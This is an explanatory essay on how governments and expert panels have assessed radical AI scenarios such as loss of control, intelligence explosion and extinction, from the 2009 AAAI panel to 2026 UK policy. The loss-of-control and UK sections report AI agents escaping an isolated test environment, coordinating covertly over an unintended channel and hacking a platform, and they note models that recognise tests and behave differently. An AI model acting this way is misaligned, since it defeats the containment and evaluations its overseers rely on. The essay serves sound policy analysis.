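# Regular reassessment of radical AI scenarios by researchers and governments

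## What counts as a radical AI scenario, and what it means to keep reassessing one

A radical AI scenario is a description of events in which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the human situation drastically, and perhaps irreversibly, for good or ill. For example, AI systems might take over the work of improving AI, people might lose control of systems they built, or humanity might die out. The economy might also change more in a few years than it once did in generations. Governments have to set budgets even though researchers disagree about how likely these events are, and some think parts of these scenarios are impossible.

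In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether loss of control over AI would enter the National Risk Register, the British government's public list of emergencies to prepare for. In his written reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) said that the register already referred to AI as a "chronic risk" and that the technology department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. He added that all risks in the national register are "kept under review", a phrase that doesn't specify how often or how thoroughly they are reviewed.

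The ministry could dismiss the scenario, and some experts would support that choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped guide, cites researchers who argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The ministry could instead act as if the scenario were true. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, came close to this in July 2026 when it proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

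The remaining option is to make a provisional decision and set a date for the next one. The ministry might fund a small team this year, record why it chose that size, and ask the team the same questions again in six months. The ministry still has to decide whether to spend money now. This approach responds to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

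The British case moved quickly. In March the AI minister, Narayan, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that many experts take the possibility of losing control of AI seriously. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute reported incidents in which AI agents, systems that pursue long tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their operators intended. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons science committee sent a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking for the government's view of one incident, in which OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Narayan told Parliament of £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents.

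By the end of November the AI Security Institute was warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget had also put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Only part of that money concerns loss of control. Still, a ministry that had ended its assessment in February would have had to restart it quickly, whereas one with a review scheduled for August would have had people ready to read the evidence.

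### The scenarios

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that capability rises very fast. Parts of the loop already exist. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The institute calls this the automation of AI research and development, and reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention. Even full automation might not produce an explosion. The institute sees reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up, and Bengio and colleagues mention that shortages of data or energy could slow it. In the hopeful version, the loop yields medicines and scientific results in months instead of decades,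 and people stay in charge of it.

Loss of control is when AI systems act outside effective human control and regaining it is very hard or impossible. The difficulty of regaining control is the most important part of this definition. In the summer's incidents, according to Narayan, an agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment, and in one case hundreds of agents coordinated for several days over an unintended channel. These were serious failures of containment. But when the AI Security Institute detected its own incident, it stopped the activity and investigated, which people could not do after a full loss of control. Narayan also told Parliament that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

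Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control in the full sense. The systems must be capable enough to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them with the access to do so. These conditions describe active loss of control. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer direct events, even though no system has evaded their control. The hopeful counterpart is a world in which people delegate many decisions to AI but can take them back. Lawmakers have begun to write loss of control into rules. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, cite California's Senate Bill 53, a bill in the US Senate and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI.

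Human extinction is an outcome that more than one course of events could lead to. Bengio and colleagues treat it as the most extreme result of losing control of AI, one that some experts consider plausible and others implausible. Narayan, the AI minister, suggested in December 2026 that the possibility worries him (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). Extinction can't be studied after the fact, so an assessor can only watch for the steps that might lead to it.

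Sudden economic transformation is the scenario in which hope and fear are hardest to separate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, traces the term "transformative AI" to the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. Growth on that scale could make whole populations rich. But some of the economists cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that wages and employment could fall sharply if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks; others expect modest effects. How sudden the change would be is also disputed. ChatGPT had 100 million users within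 two months, but wide use is not the same as a transformed economy. American manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity.

Any of these scenarios could happen without the others. Passive loss of control could occur without an intelligence explosion, and an economy could transform while humans stay firmly in charge. An assessor who combines them into one question about "AI risk" will struggle to tell which scenario new evidence bears on.

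### Artificial general intelligence, and why its date depends on its definition

Much of the argument about timing concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A common definition, close to the one in OpenAI's charter, is AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition that covers all or almost all cognitive tasks. Some forecasters require AI to match the best human professionals rather than typical ones. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used a psychological model of human cognition to divide general intelligence into ten domains, then scored AI systems against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

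The wording of a scenario can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers summarised by Sarma and colleagues, the median estimate gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of the 69-year gap arises because automating labour takes economic deployment as well as capability. A minister who hears only one date will not know how much the forecast depends on the wording.

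Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when its effects become measurable in productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Officials responsible for retraining workers can follow the labour market, but those responsible for security can't wait for its data, because dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology may arrive before AGI, however it is defined.

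It also depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a protective measure and the measure taking effect. RAND researchers saw this in 2024 in tabletop exercises, guided role-plays in which participants make decisions as an invented crisis unfolds. The participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

### Scenarios, forecasts, scanning and model testing

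People who assess radical scenarios draw on several kinds of work whose results are easy to confuse. Loss of control can illustrate each kind.

Scenario writing produces a story, such as one in which a company lets AI agents run its data centres, the monitoring fails, the agents copy themselves to other servers, and nobody can shut them all down. The UK Government Office for Science describes scenarios in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) as "compelling stories about a range of different possible futures". The writer doesn't assign the story a probability, and vivid detail doesn't make it more likely.

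A forecast is a probability or date attached to a defined event, such as a 3 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will run for a month on machines that its developer cannot shut down. Official guides often use the word more narrowly, for models that project past trends forward. GO-Science warns that such models rest on a fixed view of how the system works and become unreliable over the longer term as the world changes. The Canadian government's foresight trainers give similar advice in Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 1* and complain that people often confuse forecasting with foresight, which aims at strategies that hold up across many plausible futures. Sarma and colleagues deliberately bring the two closer together. They want planners to treat AGI forecasts much as defence planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, preparing for them without first agreeing on their probability.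 That is reasonable advice about preparation, but anyone who later wants to judge the forecasters' accuracy will still need the probability.

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that current plans do not cover. For example, someone scanning might notice that AI agents at several companies have started leaving messages for one another, before anyone has a scenario in which this matters. Policy Horizons Canada calls scanning an essential first step in foresight, and Cuhls (2020) argues in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* that it is only one part of foresight. Somebody still has to work out what the signals might lead to.

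Model testing, usually called evaluation, examines existing AI systems by setting them tasks under controlled conditions and recording what they do. In results published in May 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Extending that trend to 2028 turns a measurement of present models into a forecast, which depends on further assumptions. Reassuring results also need careful interpretation. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so a model may behave differently once it is in use.

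### What makes reassessment a standing practice

A single study can use all these methods and still go out of date within months. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and needed two updates that autumn because, according to Sarma and colleagues, capabilities advanced too fast for the annual cycle. The second edition has also aged. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that agents lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous operation that loss of control would require. Seven months later Narayan described agents that had worked for hours or days with little or no further instruction. That may still fall well short of the capacity Bengio and colleagues had in mind, but anyone relying on their judgement would want to check first whether agents still lack that capacity.

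Reassessment becomes a standing practice when a named body repeats it on a schedule, asks the same questions each time, keeps a public record of its earlier answers, and has a way to get its answers to the people who make decisions. The schedule ensures that someone checks in quiet periods as well as after a scandal, and a quiet year is also evidence. The record keeps assessors from forgetting their earlier views or making them look better in hindsight. Keeping the questions fixed is harder than it sounds. The second edition of the international report left out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the first had covered, to concentrate on emerging risks. It kept loss of control, so readers can compare the two editions on that subject but not on the four dropped subjects.

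It is easy to neglect how a reassessment will inform decisions. GO-Science advises that futures work has an effect when decision-makers take part in it, rather than receiving a finished report at the end. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations, so each government that wants to act on their findings has to work out for itself how to use them in its decisions.

The working cycle has six steps:

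1. Write the scenarios as sequences of steps that evidence could confirm or undermine.
2. Watch for signs of those steps, and for developments that no scenario foresaw.
3. Grade the evidence by how much it really bears on each scenario.
4. Estimate probabilities or dates for defined events.
5. Decide what the changed assessment should set in motion.
6. Repeat on the appointed date, or sooner if events require it.

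GO-Science begins similar work with scanning, under the headings of what is changing, what this means and what to do now. Starting from scenarios instead helps people know what to look for, but it can also narrow their view, so the second step includes developments that were not in any scenario.

People monitoring a scenario track indicators, which are observable signs of how likely or how near it is. One widely used indicator is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A trigger is an indicator value, fixed in advance, that sets off an early review or a prepared action. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers that should make planners revisit any assumption of slow progress: AI systems finishing multi-week software projects on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half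 of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments will be too infrequent if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, so choosing how often to review a scenario already involves guessing how fast AI will advance.

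## What expert panels concluded from 2009 to 2026

The longest record of AI researchers reassessing radical scenarios begins in 2008, when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, later turned the idea into a Stanford University study intended to publish a report every five years for a century. Its third report appeared in November 2026. The panels' conclusions now span 17 years, long enough to check whether repeating the exercise improved the answers.

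### The sceptics of 2009

Horvitz chaired the AAAI panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden. After several months of discussion by email and phone, most of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

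Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing together genetic material from different sources. The AI researchers liked the symbolism of meeting in the same place but thought their own situation was much calmer. Horvitz and Selman (2009) explained in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the biologists had faced a fast-moving technique and had recently been through a moratorium on research. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and people in the field openly called its pace somewhat disappointing.

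One of the panel's three subgroups, on "pace, concerns, control", examined the radical scenarios. Its members reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion, the "technological singularity" that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had popularised, and people losing control of their machines, and were sceptical about all of it. They thought the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary opportunities and difficulties of using AI. They suggested that the field tell outsiders about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and direct attention back to shorter-term challenges.

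The same subgroup asked for more research on methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and an account of the forms one might take, so that technical work could clarify how likely each was. It is reasonable to study something one thinks improbable, but this request was slightly at odds with the advice to reassure the public. If researchers had yet to define the event properly, they could have only a rough idea of its likelihood. Yet nobody set a date for revisiting the proposed public message or undertook to tell the public if the scientists changed their minds.

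Newspaper readers got a different message. In July 2009, a month before the interim report, The New York Times ran an article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". AAAI included it in its list of press coverage.

The panel's work on near-term problems still looks sound. The subgroup on shorter-term challenges warned that criminals and hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims and then acts in secret. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such attack at the time, and the panel wanted research on defences to start before one occurred. The subgroup on ethics and law discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm. It also considered how people would respond to machines that convincingly imitate feelings and personality, more than a decade before chatbots made such interactions common.

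### What reasons did the panel publish?

Neither a full intelligence explosion nor a full loss of control has happened, so the panel's scepticism is not a failed prediction. Even if one had happened, that wouldn't show that the panel reasoned badly, since improbable things do occur. It is fairer to judge the panel by whether it published reasons that someone could check later.

Horvitz and Selman cited, in general terms, the field's slow progress as one reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. AI researchers had repeatedly achieved less than they hoped, and anyone who had watched this for decades had grounds to discount talk of an explosion. But the panel's remit was the long term, and slow progress is better evidence that an explosion won't happen soon than that it will never happen.

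The subgroup also recommended "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but Horvitz and Selman reported this recommendation without giving the rationale. They didn't specify a probability or time period for "low likelihood", or name the technical obstacles that made the panel comfortable. If the panel had written, for example, that an intelligence explosion was unlikely as long as machines could not recognise objects in a photograph, researchers would have known to reassess that judgment a few years later.

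Machine perception changed some AI researchers' minds about radical AI scenarios. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a later talk, Selman wrote that the general feeling in 2009 was that developments needed careful study but no urgent action. Panel members thought the warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

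He gave several reasons. The main one was that computers were finally starting to see and hear. For fifty years researchers had built methods for reasoning, planning and decision-making that assumed perceptual input would come from elsewhere. Now they could connect those methods to systems that perceived the world. Large companies had also entered the field, with bigger engineering teams than it had ever had.

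Selman's phrase "a good fraction" was the impression of a well-placed observer and was not based on a survey. He also listed as an open problem the common sense needed to understand sentences such as "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam". A person sees at once that "it" refers to the table. Current language models handle such sentences easily.

Selman noted that the field had not predicted the success of neural networks. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, and many researchers had given up on them, but they began to work well once people had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. A member of a later panel explained a later surprise in almost the same way.

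### From one panel to a hundred-year study

Horvitz thought a single study could not deal with the questions the AAAI panel had raised. His framing memo for a new project, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), proposed a programme with "a long gaze into the future" and an archive that each generation of researchers could add to. He chose a university as the most stable host and approached Stanford early in 2014. Stanford accepted the proposal that June. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) dates the start of the project, usually called AI100, to December 2014 and its first report to September 2016. The project's endowment is supposed to last as long as Stanford does.

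A Standing Committee with rotating membership runs the study. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel, which spends about a year assessing how AI is advancing and affecting people, then publishes its findings and recommendations. The committee can set the panel's terms of reference, and it presents the results to organisations that might use them. Stanford keeps the reports and records of deliberations in a public digital archive.

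Loss of control was one of 18 topics in Horvitz's memo. He asked whether it was possible, how it might happen, what people could do in advance to make it less likely, and what research would help. He distinguished a slow, insidious route to uncontrollable machines from a rapid one. Under another heading, he asked how well researchers had predicted past advances in AI.

The memo still had some of the tone of 2009. Horvitz expected that delays in bringing useful AI to hospitals, schools and roads would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. He wrote that anxieties about losing control needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", and he worried that premature fear might slow valuable research. But he left the question open, saying that studies might show the feared outcomes were infeasible or might give guidance on making them less likely.

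This design has most of what a standing practice requires, though the fixed questions came later. Its connection to decisions is weaker, because the Standing Committee can brief officials but Horvitz's design doesn't require them to respond.

### The 2016 report and life in the city

The committee asked the first Study Panel, made up of Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and 16 colleagues, to consider the next 15 years in a typical North American city, a narrower task than the memo might suggest. The panel organised its report around eight areas, none of them a natural place to discuss an intelligence explosion: transportation, service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment and entertainment.

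The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", as quoted in Horvitz's (2016) slides on the project, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. It wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and that nobody was likely to in the near future.

Both statements cover only the near term, and both were defensible in 2016. They also improve on the 2009 report because the second gives a condition that others can check: whether machines with self-sustaining long-term goals exist. AI agents now pursue tasks for hours or days with little instruction, but people usually set those tasks. The answer therefore depends on what "self-sustaining" means, which is more productive to debate than whether scientists should feel comfortable.

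The panel took economic transformation more seriously than loss of control. It expected AI to replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term. It could imagine that, over a longer period, labour might matter less than owning intellectual capital. AI might also become a radically different way of creating wealth, with everyone entitled to a share. The panel thought society could already begin debating how to distribute the gains.

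The panel was too optimistic on one subject, autonomous vehicles. According to Horvitz's summary, it expected autonomous cars, trucks, aircraft and drones to be commonplace soon, but ten years later human drivers still do most of the driving. Expert panels therefore don't always err in the same direction, and moving every predicted date earlier would have made this forecast less accurate.

### What the 2021 panel missed

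In the opening pages of its report *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, reprinted in The Science of Where Magazine, the second AI100 Study Panel described its members as people whose main work is creating AI algorithms or studying their effects on society. The panel said two features made AI100 unique, this "insider's" perspective and the plan to repeat the study for at least a hundred years.

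The panel reported substantial advances in language processing, computer vision and pattern recognition. Stanford HAI, the university institute that administers AI100, presented the report as evidence of a "renewed urgency" to understand and reduce the risks. Its announcement gave algorithmic discrimination and the use of AI for deliberate deception as examples. Both were already causing harm in 2021, so the emphasis made sense, but neither involves people losing control of a system.

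A little over a year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Iyad Rahwan, who directs research on humans and machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, served on the 2026 panel. In a German-language interview, hpd's *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* (2026), he said the 2021 report had been very positive about the potential for rapid progress but had failed to foresee the "ChatGPT moment", when AI became a mainstream subject and billions of people began to use it regularly.

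Rahwan attributed this partly to scaling, which means building AI systems with ever more data and computing power. Enlarging existing systems gave them new abilities without the scientific insights that researchers had thought smarter machines would require, so progress was faster than expected.

This closely resembles Selman's explanation of why neural networks had surprised the field. In both cases a known method became far more capable when people gave it more resources, and many experts had expected that something new would be needed first. Selman had been on the founding panel, and the lesson was available to anyone in the field, but it doesn't seem to have led the 2021 panel to expect another similar surprise.

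The five-year schedule made the omission more serious. AI100 published no new Study Panel report until November 2026, so for four years its latest assessment predated ChatGPT. A government that relied only on that assessment would have had no account of the years when AI became a subject for heads of state.

### Doubts about scaling in 2025 and 2026

AAAI returned to long-term questions during that gap. Its 2025 presidential panel included Horvitz, Selman, Stone, Alan Mackworth and Milind Tambe, all of whom had served in 2009. It also included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a prominent advocate of research on controlling advanced AI. AAAI (2025) has a chapter on AGI, to which the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio contributed. Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos also took part in a public discussion of AGI covered by AIhub, a website for AI research news. In 2009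 the society's experts had regarded interest in AGI as coming largely from outside the field.

The panel also surveyed AI researchers. About three quarters of the respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

That result does not establish that experts consider AGI distant, although people often cite it as evidence that they do. A researcher might think that scaling alone will fail and still expect a new technique to succeed within five years. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time. Since the survey, developers have relied heavily on training models to reason and on giving them more time to work on each answer. Some researchers would call this more scaling and others would call it something new, so if AGI arrived by that route, they could disagree about whether the majority had been wrong.

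The third AI100 panel reached a related conclusion in 2026: scaling had driven the main advances of the previous five years but was running into limits. New high-quality data is becoming scarce, and computing power for the most advanced models costs too much, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who had also served on the AAAI panel, chaired the 12-member group.

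The panel did not predict a slowdown in AI progress, which could continue even if scaling reached a limit. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the report's 12 main conclusions. The last is that the pace since 2021 was unprecedented and that few people had predicted where AI would be. The panel wrote that the next five years should be just as surprising if that pace continues. It also said AI was already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed were beyond its reach.

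The tone on radical risks has changed strikingly since 2009, when the AAAI panel linked fears of losing control to popular novels and films. The 2026 panel wrote that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". It described cybersecurity as a major area for abuse of AI and one where powerful systems might themselves cause harm. But none of its 12 conclusions mentions AGI, an intelligence explosion or loss of control by name, so a reader comparing them with the 2009 judgement has to guess which science fiction the panel meant.

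The panel was much less convinced about economic transformation. It found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed that of earlier booms, and that the chipmaker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of American stock market gains in 2025. Yet it saw no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. "AI is not yet paying its way", it wrote. This suggests that the panel was probably not just swept along by enthusiasm. The finding also fits Sarma and colleagues' point that measurable effects come later than the capability.

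The panel also warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it". It was already becoming outdated on the day of publication, when the AI Futures Project released a forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described this as a large revision of their earlier views. Later that month Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that such forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. The panel's report does not cover this dispute, and the next AI100 report is due in 2031.

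### Memory, and its limits

Repeating the assessments did help researchers remember earlier ones, partly because the same people kept returning. Four of the seven members of the first Standing Committee, including its chair, Barbara Grosz, had been on the 2009 panel. So had Stone and four of his colleagues on the 2016 Study Panel. Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, who was also on the 2009 panel, chairs the committee now, according to AI100.

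Written records matter because people describe their earlier views differently as time passes. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman reported that the panel was "overall skeptical" of the radical views. In his 2016 slides Horvitz said the same panel had differed over the rise of superintelligence, and listed the value of repeating the exercise among its findings. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a sceptical majority can include dissenters. But the emphasis changed as the subject became more respectable, and only the 2009 report shows how strong the scepticism was.

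AI100's reports became easier to compare when the project adopted standing questions. The 2026 panel answered 12 of them and compared developments since 2021 with the previous panel's assessments. The 2016 report covered eight areas of city life instead, so after 12 years of the project, readers can compare answers question by question only between 2021 and 2026. In a talk about the report on 18 November, Wooldridge reviewed the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why insiders had underestimated how far they could scale the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. According to the announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), he would also discuss what this implies for forecasting. Horvitz had asked in 2014 how well researchers predict AI, and the project can now study that question using its own 2021 predictions.

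Repeating the assessments has done much less to correct the underestimates. Panel membership may partly explain this. Insiders understand the technology, but they have also learned the same lessons about what is hard, and in 2009 the people raising the alarm were mostly not on the panel. The outsiders were not necessarily better judges, since some of them expected a utopian singularity, and the panels never recorded their predictions in a form that would allow a comparison.

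The format of the reports probably contributed as well. Phrases such as "low likelihood", "imminent" and "near future" were vague enough that no panel had to admit to a definite error or work out how large it was. Numerical forecasts would have made errors easier to identify and measure, though they would not have guaranteed better foresight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared explicit forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had still expected progress to be slower than it was. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

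AI researchers were surprised twice when existing methods improved greatly with more computing power and data. Before declaring a scenario unlikely, a future panel could therefore write down what it expects if these methods keep improving without a conceptual breakthrough, and which obstacle would stop them. Later panels could then check those predictions.

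## The case for reassessing instead of dismissing, and the objections to it

Expert panels have often underestimated AI, but their record alone doesn't oblige a government to spend money on radical scenarios. A minister could accept that AI keeps surprising researchers and still think loss of control too remote to deserve an official's time. The argument for looking again at regular intervals has five premises:

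1. Nobody has shown that the scenarios are impossible.
2. The evidence about them changes quickly.
3. The losses could be large and irreversible.
4. Some protective measures have long lead times.
5. A review is cheap and can change the decision.

A minister can accept all five and still think a scenario improbable, so sceptics have to answer the argument too.

### How well the premises hold up

Few critics claim to have proved the scenarios impossible, though some come close to treating them that way. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a science-fiction dream of the 1990s still shapes debate about AI. They may be right about where the idea came from, but that doesn't make it false. A House of Lords committee was more cautious, according to *How could the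 United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. It thought fears for human existence were exaggerated, but it could not rule out a catastrophe and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

Still, being unable to rule something out is a very low standard, and many disasters that no ministry prepares for would meet it. Meeting that standard only means that an assessor shouldn't set the probability at zero.

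The evidence does change quickly. In November 2025, two groups with opposing views published their points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One group had written AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. The other was Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton University computer scientists whose *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both expected that in early 2029 AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently. They also thought AI would not work autonomously for long periods until it could do virtually everything as well as top humans. Within a year, agents had worked for days with little instruction, and the AI100 panel had found that AI was already transforming mathematics.

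However, some new evidence means very little. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they called this strange, because a single product update should not change anyone's view of where AI is heading. People who review the evidence every six months can give one release less weight than people who follow the daily news do.

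How far the losses could be reversed depends on the scenario. Extinction is permanent, but a government with the money and the will could compensate workers after a sudden economic change. Precautions can also do lasting damage. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few models. The risk of irreversible loss is therefore a reason to keep options open, which may or may not favour a particular precaution.

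Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits for mass layoffs won't have them ready in time. Procedure can delay even urgent decisions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that a rule requiring 15 days' public notice may have contributed to the delay. They expect advanced AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while officials would still think, meet and give notice at the usual speed.

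Governments can sometimes wait until damage occurs before they act. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers to halt trading. But regulators had the chance to learn from the crash because share prices recovered.

### What a review is worth

A cheap review can change a decision about whether to prepare for a scenario. Suppose, using invented numbers that do not estimate any real AI risk, that a scenario has a 1% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Preparing costs 10 units and halves the loss. At 1%, preparing reduces the expected loss by only 5 units, so it is not worth the cost. If a review raised the estimated probability above 2%, preparing would be worthwhile.

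Out of 1,000 ministries in this position, the scenario comes true for 10. If all 1,000 prepare, they spend 10,000 units and save 5,000, an average net loss of 5 units each. So far, the minister who dismisses the scenario is right, because dismissing it is the baseline and scores 0.

Now suppose each ministry can buy a review for 0.2 units. The review gives a warning in 80% of the cases where the scenario is real and in 10% of those where it isn't. Eight of the 10 ministries in real danger get a warning, and so do 99 of the other 990. The probability after a warning is therefore 8 in 107, or about 7.5%. If only those 107 ministries prepare, they spend 1,070 units and save 4,000. The average gain across all 1,000 is about 2.9 units, or 2.7 after paying for the review:

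0.01 × 0.8 × 500 − (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) × 10 = 4 − 1.07 = 2.93

Preparing costs 10 and saves 500 if the scenario is real, so it is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 2%. The ministry's initial estimate is 1%, and a warning raises it above 2%. A review that could never raise the estimate that far would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the ministry's decision.

| Illustrative case | Probability after a warning | Value of the review before its cost |
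|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 7.5% | 2.9 |
| False warnings in 40% of cases instead of 10% | just under 2% | 0 |
| A late warning, after which preparing saves a tenth of the loss instead of half | 7.5% | 0 |
| A starting probability of 10% instead of 1% | 47% | 0 |

So many warnings are false that a ministry learns too little from one to justify preparing. To justify it, a warning has to be slightly more than twice as likely when the scenario is real as when it isn't. The late warning is as accurate as the original, but acting on it would cost the 107 ministries 1,070 units and save only 800.

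The ministry that starts at 10% should prepare at once, because even if its review gives no warning, the probability is still 2.4%, which is high enough to justify preparing. A review of this quality could change the decision only for people who start between about 0.25% and 8.4%. Confident sceptics below that range and alarmed people above it would waste the 0.2 units they spend on the review.

The example depends on knowing the 80% and the 10%, but nobody has measured how often a review of AI scenarios would give a true or false warning, because none of the full scenarios has happened. It also assumes that the minister acts on a warning.

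### Attention to present harms

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared doomsday warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

AI ethics researchers had made similar arguments that spring. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that AI's harms are already present and result from the acts of the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, asked readers to recognise science fiction dressed up as science. Barrett (2026), in *Making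 Sense of AI Dread?*, called technology executives' apocalyptic talk a misdirection play.

The objection makes two claims, one about attention and one about companies' interests. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

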